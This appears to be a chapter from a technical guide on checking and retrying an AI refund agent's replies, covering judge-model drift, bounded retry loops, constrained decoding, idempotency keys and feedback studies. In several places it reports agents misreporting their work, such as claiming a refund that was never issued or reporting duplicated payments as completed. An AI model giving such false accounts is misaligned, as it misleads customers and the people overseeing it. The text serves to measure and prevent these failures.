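### Replacing the judge model

A new judge model has its own coverage and false failure rate, so replacing the judge can change the agent's score when the agent hasn't changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a 1,000-point scale. All five changes from an older to a newer model shifted the average score. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the average by 133 points. A school that made this change between two years could have mistaken the drop for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

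A judge's correlation with human scores was a poor guide to how harsh it was. Correlation stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Running the same judge several times made its scores more stable but not more accurate.

A newer judge model can be more lenient than the version it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores into the new. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific reasons for each.

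Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on stored examples before relying on it. If most scores fall on one value, the team shouldn't use the judge. If the new judge ranks the examples in a different order than the old one, the team should regrade the old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores shifts, the team can adjust the scale.

For its pass-or-fail judge, the shop can follow a simpler procedure. It should specify an exact model version, because some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a different model. Before switching judges, it should run the new one on the replies that people have already labelled and measure c and f again. It should then grade the same stored replies with both judges. If the old judge fails 24 of 100 and the new one fails 31, the extra seven failures come from the change of judge. Any comparison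 between two versions of the agent should use the same judge for both.

Regrading a small fixed set at intervals can also reveal an unannounced change. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Partway through the study, a provider withdrew one of the judges. The shop should therefore regrade with both the old and new judges while the old one is still available.

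## Checking an output before release and retrying within a limit

Once the shop has measured how often its checks are wrong, it can run them on the agent's replies before sending them to the customer. When a reply fails, the agent can try again up to a fixed number of times (a **bounded retry**).

### The loop step by step

The harness runs this loop for each request. `record` holds the evidence the checks need, such as the order, the written policy and the refunds in the database.

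```
answer(request, record):
    seen = empty list
    feedback = none

    repeat up to 3 times:
        reply = write_reply(request, record, feedback)
        if reply is in seen: leave the loop
        add reply to seen

        problems = every code check that reply fails
        if there are no problems:
            verdict, reason = judge(reply, record)
            if verdict is PASS: send reply and finish
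            if verdict is UNKNOWN or missing: leave the loop
            problems = reason

        feedback = reply and problems   (or none, to start afresh)

    use the fallback
```

The kettle reply, which reported a $38 refund that didn't exist, fails `true_amounts`, so the shop doesn't pay for a judge call. The second attempt might read: "I'm sorry about the kettle. Our payment service didn't respond, so I can't confirm your refund yet. A colleague will check it today." This reply passes the code checks and goes to the judge. (The harness then has to alert a colleague, or the new reply will be false too.)

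Code checks run first because they are faster and cheaper than a judge call. The harness runs all of them even if one fails, so the feedback can list every problem at once. Without feedback, a retry can only improve through random variation in the model's output.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, recommends asking again after a format error but stopping if the call to the model fails. A missing verdict must never count as a pass. The catalogue describes one system that recorded a "yes" when it couldn't reach the judge, and another that recorded "clean" when it couldn't read the answer.

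They also suggest combining code checks with a model's judgment so that each can only make the outcome stricter. In one hackathon entry, an agent had to refuse 300 of 500 synthetic invoices. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, and code checks alone let through 89. Requiring both to approve let none through, but held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices. In a blind test before the team added more checks, the combination had let through 29 of 600, so some of the later success probably came from checks written for failures the team had already seen.

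When the attempts run out, the shop needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the agent. It can send a message that an employee wrote in advance, tell the customer that the agent can't handle the request, or pass the case to a person along with the failed replies and the reasons they failed. It shouldn't send the best failed reply unless that reply's only fault is acceptable, such as having 130 words when the limit is 120.

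### Why code counts the attempts

The shop could instead tell the model to check its own reply and make at most three attempts. The model would then have to keep count, remember earlier failures and decide when to stop while writing the reply. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, argue that these duties compete with the task, and that a model's statement that it has finished isn't an independent check. In their harness, the model proposes an answer, but only external code can accept it. They didn't compare this with a loop run by the model, so they haven't measured the benefit. But the model that wrote "Your refund has been issued" could easily have approved its own reply.

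The harness should also stop retrying when an answer repeats. A code check will return the same verdict on the same text, so another round wastes money. A judge might change its verdict, but then a reply it had already rejected could get through. Free text rarely repeats word for word, so the shop could compare key details of the replies, such as the decision and the amount.

### Assert and Suggest

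*DSPy Assertions* (2023) introduced an early version of this loop to DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language model calls. The developer wrote a condition that the model's output should meet, such as a search query of at most 100 characters, and a message to show the model if the output failed. DSPy then added the failed output and the message to the prompt and retried the step, up to twice by default.

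When the retries ran out, the `Assert` construct halted the program with an error, while `Suggest` logged the failure and let the program continue. The shop would want `Assert` for a false refund claim and `Suggest` for a reply that is slightly too long.

DSPy no longer supports either construct. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, `BestOfN` and `Refine` replaced them in version 2.6. Both run a step up to N times, score each output with a function the developer supplies, and stop when a score reaches a threshold. `Refine` also has a model write feedback between attempts.

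If no output reaches the threshold, `BestOfN` returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the shop scores each reply 1 if its refund claim is true and 0 if it is false. If all three replies make a false claim, `BestOfN` still returns one of them. A developer who wants the old behaviour of `Assert` has to check the returned output again and block it if it fails.

### Enforcing a format

Developers can often prevent format failures instead of retrying after them. Suppose the shop wants the refund's status and amount in separate fields. It can describe this schema in the prompt, validate the output and retry if it is invalid. Or it can use constrained decoding, which converts the schema into a grammar. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the grammar. If the amount must be a number, the model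 can't start it with a quotation mark.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises "No retries needed for schema violations", but it also says the output may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit partway through. Providers also support only some kinds of rule. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* excludes limits on numbers and text length, so the shop would still need separate checks for a maximum refund and its word limit. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of extracted data can fall even when the output fits the schema.

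Constrained decoding can't make up for a model's poor understanding of a task either. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema. With it, all of them did, including prices that two models had previously written as text instead of numbers. But one model, told to search the web and send an email, requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another requested both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

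Many rules about content don't fit in a schema. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) gives the example of a circuit in which one point must connect to a second pin. Only three of the circuits that GPT-4o mini designed (2.0%) broke the schema, so constrained decoding would have prevented few of its failures, and validation remains useful. Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* describes a toolkit that validates an agent's final output and, if it doesn't match, prompts the agent again, up to a retry limit.

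### Schema failures in nine models

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied what happens when only the prompt enforces the schema. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema in JSON, a text format for structured data. After a failure, the program sent the error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts.

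| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | The schema itself instead of data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text over a length limit |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form |
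| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over a length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form |

Of the 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed, but without Haiku 4.5 the rate was 9.3%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed about equally often but for three different reasons, so a developer who saw only the failure rate wouldn't know what to fix.

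Markdown wrappers caused 681 of the 1,126 failures. A program can strip the wrapper without another model call, but only 48.0% of the wrapped outputs were valid once unwrapped. Most of the others also had text over a length limit. The validator couldn't parse the wrapped output, so its error message didn't include the length problem, and the model received no feedback about it until a later attempt.

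Haiku 4.5 wrapped its first attempt in all 475 steps it ran. With retries, it eventually passed 451. In the other 24, the same field was too long on every attempt, and in 23 of those the model received the message about length only once, before its last attempt. Haiku 4.5 averaged 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with the three it would have needed without failures.

Stopping when an error message repeats, as a program by Handschuh and colleagues does, can abandon steps that would later pass. In these counts, Haiku 4.5 wrapped both its first and second attempts in 165 steps. A loop with this rule would have abandoned all 165, but 142 of them later passed.

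Some failures came from the limits rather than the models. Sonnet 4.6 exceeded a length limit 18 times, mostly by a small margin, and all 18 outputs passed when Verma applied higher limits. The shop should look at the lengths of good replies before setting its word limit. Verma didn't test constrained decoding. Every retry included an error message, so it's unclear how much the feedback helped beyond the effect of trying again.

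### What retries do when a check is imperfect

A validator rarely misjudges whether an output fits a schema, but the shop's other checks make mistakes more often. Suppose that, as in the earlier table of 100 refund replies, 20% of replies are bad and these other checks together have a coverage of 0.8 and a false failure rate of 0.1. One attempt then releases a good reply for 72% of requests and a bad one for 4%, and holds back the other 24%.

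If each retry is independent and has the same chances, a second attempt happens for 24% of requests and a third for 24% of those. After up to three attempts:

- bad reply released: 4% × (1 + 0.24 + 0.24²) = 5.2%
- no reply released: 0.24³ = 1.4%

But some requests are harder than others. Suppose instead that the agent always gets the same 20% of requests wrong and the rest right, and that the check's errors are independent on each new reply. Each request in that 20% ends with a bad reply unless the check rejects all three attempts, which has a probability of 0.8³. The share of all requests that end with a bad reply is therefore 0.20 × (1 − 0.8³), or 9.8%.

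| | Good reply released | Bad reply released | No reply released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 72.0% | 4.0% | 24.0% |
| Up to three, independent | 93.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Up to three, same requests always wrong | 79.9% | 9.8% | 10.3% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for this. If a is the chance that an attempt is good and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then after N independent attempts

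share of requests with a good reply = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

For the shop, a is 0.72 and s is 0.76. The share of requests that get a good reply can't exceed 0.72/0.76, or 94.7%, however many attempts the shop allows. With unlimited retries, the other 5.3% get a bad reply. If the same 20% of requests go wrong on every attempt, unlimited retries eventually release a bad reply to all of them.

In practice, failures cluster on particular problems. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B, an older model, on average solved each problem in a maths test 27% of the time. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

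The shop can check its own records to see whether failures cluster on the same requests. If attempts are independent, 76% of second attempts would pass, the same as first attempts. If the same requests always go wrong, only 43% would. In that case, about 5% of the replies released on the first attempt would be bad, compared with 31% on the second and 78% on the third. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this tendency in programming, where problems that needed more attempts were usually harder and produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. An employee should therefore review replies from later attempts separately.

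Each retry gives a weak check another chance to miss a bad reply, so improving the check can help more than adding attempts. With a coverage of 0.95, three attempts at requests that always go wrong would release 2.9% bad replies instead of 9.8%. Retrying would also add fewer bad replies if the check made the same error each time, because a check that caught the first wrong reply would then catch the others.

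Asking several judges about the same reply may not fix a weak check. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one maths set were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Majority voting makes released answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on the maths set but not on a set of science questions.

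A retry can also spoil a good reply that the check wrongly failed. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt gained only 8 correct answers out of 1,319 questions, which could be due to chance.

### Retrying an agent that has already acted

The shop's loop rewrites only the reply. Rerunning the whole agent is riskier because it may already have issued the refund. When the payment service timed out in the kettle trial, the agent couldn't determine whether the request had never arrived, had succeeded without a confirmation, or was still in progress. A second request is correct in the first case but could refund the customer twice in the other two. Some payment services block refunds that total more than the customer paid, which would prevent a second refund on the $38 kettle order. But a $38 refund on a $90 order could still go out twice.

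In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they looked up the result before trying again. When the request was still in progress, the lookup found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

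Waiting before the lookup works only if the shop knows the longest time a request can take. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. With automatic retries by the software beneath the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

An idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action however many times a program requests it, solves most of this problem. Before the first refund request, the shop's harness creates and stores a key such as `refund-4417-1`, then sends it with that request and every retry. If the original request arrives late, the payment service recognises the key and returns the first result instead of paying again. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The rest occurred because the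 agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

The harness, not the model, should therefore choose the key. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The harness also has to keep the key the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent, the action, its details and a time period, so a retry in the next period would get a new key and could pay again. Using an identifier for the customer's request instead of the time period is safer.

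If the payment service doesn't accept keys and the result is unclear, the case should go to a person. Li found fewer duplicates when agents couldn't look up the result (13%) than when they could (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human operator.

Rollback restores the state from before an action. The shop can do this for changes in its own database by grouping them so that all take effect or none do. It can't undo a sent email or a completed payment this way. If the agent refunds $83 instead of $38, the shop can ask for $45 back, but the customer may refuse. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because even a successful correction doesn't erase the mistake.

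The shop should therefore run its most important checks before the payment. The agent proposes a refund, and the harness checks the customer's identity, the order and the amount. If they pass, the harness sends the request with its key. Once the database shows the result, the agent can write the reply, and the loop can retry that reply without repeating the refund.

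## How many retries help and what feedback the model needs

The shop's loop allows up to three attempts and puts the failed reply and its problems into the next prompt. Both choices affect how often a retry works. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can run tests on each new attempt instead of having people grade it.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In Self-Refine, an early retry method from 2023, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it without any outside check. The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* reports that self-correction can make answers worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. Self-correction also can't supply a fact the model lacks. If the refund agent's prompt leaves out the return policy and the agent therefore writes that customers have 60 days to return an item, rereading the reply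 won't reveal that the limit is 30.

Test results come from outside the model, but they don't guarantee a better second attempt. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Olausson and colleagues in which GPT-4 benefited substantially from repairing its own programs, while the weaker GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

### How much each repair adds

In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much each additional repair helped. They ran five repair tools, one in two versions, with three low-cost models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini). Each tool made a first attempt and then up to ten repairs. The table shows how much each repair increased the number of completed tasks, as a share of the number completed before that repair, averaged over the models.

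| Tool | Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | Writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
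| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | Writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and many tools needed fewer. The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter suggest one reason for the differences. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when the first prompt left out the tests, but added less than 5% when the prompt included them. Much of the apparent benefit of repair therefore probably came from giving the model requirements that the developer could have included from the start.

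Kiecker and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between neighbouring repairs may be chance. They also had no comparison group of retries that sampled again without feedback, and gains would be expected to fall even if the feedback did nothing. Suppose half of the shop's failed requests have a 50% chance of success on every retry, and the other half have a 5% chance. The first retry fixes 27.5% of the original failures, the second 14.9%, the third 8.5% and the fourth 5.3%, because the easy requests tend to succeed early and leave the hard ones.

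### Testing feedback against a placebo

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used a placebo, as in medical trials, to separate the effect of the information in feedback from the effect of receiving any feedback. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 378 short programming tasks. When a program failed, the model got up to eight retries, with one of four additions to the original prompt. The placebo addition was the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, with no information about why.

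| Added to the prompt after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing (a new sample) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it is wrong (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and the test result | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Retrying with feedback raised the 1.5B model's success rate by 12.2 points over no retry, but the rate was still 6.1 points lower than with a new sample. Giving the model the test result, which included the failing input, the expected value and the actual value, made no significant difference compared with the placebo at any model size. At 7B, new samples succeeded as often as the other kinds of retry. New samples also used the fewest tokens at every size, while diagnosing the fault first used 2.5 to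 5.5 times as many.

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring. A model shown its failed program tends to reproduce it with small edits, whereas a new sample can take a different approach. Between 33% and 68% of retries that included the failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of new samples. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt had no significant effect, so the longer prompt probably didn't cause the penalty.

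Anchoring was about as strong in the 7B model as in the smaller ones, but it did less harm, probably because a better model's failed program is closer to a correct one. The same pattern appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo scored 13.8 points lower than a new sample at 1.3B and 4.5 points lower at 6.7B.

A second placebo study partly contradicts the first on the value of test results. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs had passed. Retries that included only the failed program solved 18 fewer cases than new samples did. Adding facts from the failed tests made up the difference, so that both methods solved 26 cases. These facts also helped more than generic advice in the same format, but that advantage reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be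 reliable. Both studies suggest that very small models should start again instead of repairing their own work.

New samples help only if they differ. In Verma's retries, the model chose tokens partly at random, at a temperature of 0.8. If it had always picked the most likely next token, every new sample would have been the same program.

### Feedback that lists the alternatives

Ray and Goyal used their code-controlled loop to test what an error message should contain. Two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, each played 50 small text games in which the player moves between rooms and handles objects. In each game, the model could submit up to four plans of up to four commands each, and it won if a plan reached the goal.

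In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The basic error message indicated only that the command wasn't admissible. A more detailed version included the command and its location in the plan. The fullest versions also listed up to 12 commands that would have worked, including taking the spork from the chest. With that list, the model replaced the faulty command and won.

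| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen wins out of 50 | Llama wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The alternatives accounted for most of the gain. Prose worked about as well as labelled fields, although the fields led to slightly fewer calls. More attempts didn't make up for missing information. On 15 of the games with the basic message, raising the limit from four calls to eight added no wins for either model. With alternatives, Llama's wins rose from 9 to 11.

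In these games, the models always chose the most likely next token, which limits how much a retry can vary. But when Ray and Goyal repeated 20 games with some randomness, Qwen still won only 5 or 6 with the basic message, compared with 13 to 16 when it had the alternatives.

### Another draw or new information

A retry can help by giving the model another random draw or new information. Kiecker and colleagues' repairs provided both, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Verma separated the two and found that the improvement came from the new draw. Ray and Goyal gave every group the same maximum number of calls, so the large differences between groups must come mostly from the information. But every retry in their study included the rejected plan, so they couldn't test whether a new sample without that plan would have beaten the basic error message, as it did in Verma's study.

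The value of feedback probably depends on how directly the model can use it. A failed test might show that a function returned 7 instead of 9, but not which line to change, whereas a list of valid commands includes the replacement for an invalid one. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) argue that a crash usually occurs near the faulty line, while a wrong result appears only at the end, and a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. In Arimbur's experiments, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of wrong results.

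Feedback can help even when it doesn't describe the particular failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a 7B model write programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the harness added short instructions that matched the fault, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, and the model wrote a new program. The model recovered from 85.3% of failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% when it only sampled new programs. But it recovered from 86.1% when the instructions were meant for a different fault, and from the same share when each task had one fixed set of instructions.

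Aphale and Singh then put the fixed instructions in the first prompt, along with a reworded request. Success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. But instructions can do harm when they don't fit the task. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, advice to grip objects at the centre reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

If the refund agent states the wrong time limit, the shop could send back any of these messages:

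- "The reply doesn't match the policy."
- "The second sentence says customers have 60 days to request a refund."
- "The second sentence says customers have 60 days to request a refund. The policy allows 30 days for a refund and 60 days for store credit."

The last message gives the model what it needs to correct the reply. But if the same correction helps with many requests, the shop should put that part of the policy in the first prompt. The shop's feedback also shouldn't suggest a statement just because it would pass the check. For example, listing "your refund has been issued" as an acceptable phrase could lead the model to make another false claim.

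### Larger and newer models

The three July experiments used small or inexpensive models, so they don't show whether anchoring still outweighs feedback in stronger ones. The penalty Verma found had already shrunk to a tie at 7B, which suggests that anchoring may not. Several other studies compared feedback with fresh attempts on larger models.

Arimbur compared up to four repairs with five independent samples on 164 short programming problems. Adnan and Kuhn allowed up to six more attempts on tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed six times. They compared new samples with a loop that showed the model an execution trace, which is its program annotated with the values the variables took when it ran. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 75 real software bugs. After each failure, the agent started again from the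 original files, either with the transcript of the failed attempt or with no mention of the failure.

| Study | Model | Fresh attempts | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Arimbur | Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| Adnan and Kuhn, general programming | Qwen2.5 7B | 26.2% | 29.1% |
| Adnan and Kuhn, general programming | Qwen2.5 72B | 15.9% | 27.1% |
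| Adnan and Kuhn, competition problems | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | 29.8% | 39.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 54.1% |

Arimbur's percentages cover all problems, while the others cover only tasks that had already failed. Within each study, feedback tends to work better with larger models, except on the competition problems. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that failures on those problems more often come from using the wrong algorithm, in which case a trace accurately records the steps of that algorithm.

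These results aren't conclusive. Arimbur's repairs used no randomness, while the independent samples did, so the comparison changed two things at once. Ye and colleagues' advantage for the transcript wasn't statistically significant for either model, and the uncertainty range for GPT-5.4 ran from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29. Still, the transcript's specific contents seem to matter. In a follow-up, telling GPT-5.4 mini only that it had failed made no significant difference, while giving it the transcript raised the share of failures resolved by 12.2 points compared with that notice.

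Feedback can also lead to narrow fixes. Of the GPT-5.4 mini retries that passed the tests for the original bug, 11 of 71 broke other tests when the agent had seen the transcript, compared with 3 of 54 when it had started afresh. The refund agent could similarly add a missing deduction but cut the explanation of when the money will arrive. The shop's loop therefore has to rerun every check on each new reply, including the checks that the previous reply passed.

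Anchoring hasn't disappeared in larger models either. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models including Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on maths and programming problems when they made independent attempts than when they saw their earlier answers. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code didn't reduce accuracy, so the researchers attribute the gap mainly to models exploring less when they see earlier answers. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, even though the prompt reported the error each time.

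Some newer models can follow precise feedback reliably. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts with an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each failure, a program reported how many words to add or remove and which phrases were missing. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus managed only 43.0%. Model size predicted success poorly. Starting from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B only 15.8%. The refund agent's word limit is easier to meet because any length up to 120 words will do, so a strong model should rarely need more than one retry.

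The quality of the check limits the gain from test feedback, even for a strong model. In *ExecCritic* (2026), GPT-5.6 fixed 81.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without test feedback, 85.7% with feedback from tests that a model had written, and 89.7% with feedback from the benchmark's own tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model-written tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's tests raised it to 73.4%. Better tests improve both the feedback and the decision about when to stop, so these figures don't isolate the value of the feedback messages.

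Sometimes an agent doesn't retry a wrong fix because the fix passed the agent's own check. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 200 bugs, using each model in its developer's programming agent. Preventing the agents from running the project's code lowered the success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In 81% to 100% of the failed cases, the fix had passed the tests the agent chose to run but failed the official ones, so a higher retry limit wouldn't have helped.

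### Setting a limit from the shop's own logs

These studies support starting with one or two retries, but the best limit depends on the model and the checks. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering kept improving for up to ten rounds, while others often stopped improving after one or two. The shop can measure how many rounds its own agent takes to stop improving.

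If the loop always stops after three attempts, the shop can't tell from its existing logs what a fourth would achieve. To find out, it should replay stored requests on a copy of the database with a higher limit, such as five attempts. For every attempt, it should record the request, the feedback, the reply, the result of each check and the cost. An employee then grades the replies that passed, because the checks will have passed some bad ones.

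The shop can estimate the value of each retry as

value = V × good replies − H × bad replies − c × requests retried

where V is what a good reply saves compared with the fallback, H is the net cost of sending a bad reply instead of using the fallback, and c is the cost of one retry. Suppose a good reply saves $4 of an employee's time, a bad one costs $20, and a retry costs 5 cents. Of 1,000 stored requests, 240 fail on the first attempt.

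| Retry | Requests retried | Good replies that pass | Bad replies that pass | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 122 | 8 | $316.00 | $316.00 |
| 2 | 110 | 35 | 5 | $34.50 | $350.50 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 5 | −$63.50 | $287.00 |
| 4 | 55 | 4 | 4 | −$66.75 | $220.25 |

The running total is highest after two retries, so the limit should be three attempts in all. A rule based only on the number of passing replies would have allowed the third retry, which still produces 15 passes. The case for the second retry is weak, because its value would have been −$13.50 if two of its 35 good replies had been bad. The shop should grade more replies from that retry before relying on the result. It should also calculate this separately for each kind of failure, because a reply that is slightly too long may be much easier to fix than one with a false refund claim.

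Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, offer another way to find a stopping point. They fit a curve to the effectiveness of successive attempts:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness has fallen by θ percent after

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

Phi-4 14B has a λ of 0.768, so its effectiveness falls by 80% after 2.1 attempts, rounded up to three. The curve leaves out the cost of bad replies and fitted some models poorly, so the shop's table is a better basis for a retry limit. The study also found that clearing the conversation at the stopping point and starting again raised Phi-4's success rate from 93.3% to 96.3% without increasing the total number of attempts. All nine models did better with at least one of the two restart points tested, although two did slightly worse with the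 earlier one.

The shop should therefore test which kind of retry works best as well as how many to allow. It can retry each failed request in three ways: with the original prompt alone, with a notice that the reply failed, and with the full feedback. Each method should have the same limit on attempts or cost. Because all the methods are tested on the same requests, a paired test such as McNemar's can compare the results. Ye and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take about 106 to 210 tasks with failures, so a few dozen requests can reveal only large differences.

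If resampling without feedback works as well as retrying with it, a team can use whichever costs less. According to Adnan and Kuhn's 2026 study, feedback that makes each call r times as long must reduce the number of calls by a fraction of at least 1 − 1/r to break even. For example, feedback that makes calls 20% longer must reduce their number by about 17%.

The shop should then test the chosen retry limit and type of feedback on requests it kept out of the comparison. It should replay the stored requests whenever it changes the model or a check, since either change can alter how many retries are worthwhile.

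## Building a suite of tasks

The shop sets its retry limit by replaying requests that customers happened to send. Rare but costly situations, such as a refund that the payment service never confirms, may appear only once or twice in those requests. The shop chooses the tasks in an evaluation suite, so it can include every important situation in every run.

### Where the tasks come from

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a suite this small can detect. Teams often delay building one because they think they need hundreds of tasks. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks because later changes have smaller effects. According to *AI Evals*, suites often grow to 100 or more examples as teams add each failure they confirm. Both numbers are based on experience rather than experiments.

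The shop already has most of the material it needs to write tasks. Its developers try the same few requests by hand before each release, customers complain about particular replies, and the employee who handles refunds has notes from reading transcripts. The shop can start with the failures that hurt customers most. Huo and colleagues advise linking each complaint to its transcript, so that whoever writes the task can see what the agent did as well as what the customer noticed.

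Real transcripts contain names and addresses, which the shop has to replace. The replacements must keep whatever caused the failure. If the agent confused order 4417 with order 4471, changing the second number to 9052 would remove the difficulty.

The shop can invent requests for situations that rarely occur. Asking a model for "test questions" produces generic, repetitive ones, so *AI Evals* suggests first listing the ways requests differ, such as the customer's problem, the time since delivery and the number of orders. Someone writes about 20 combinations by hand, a model adds more, and a separate prompt turns each combination into a customer's message. Invented requests can't show how common a failure is, and the shop should compare them with real ones as soon as it can.

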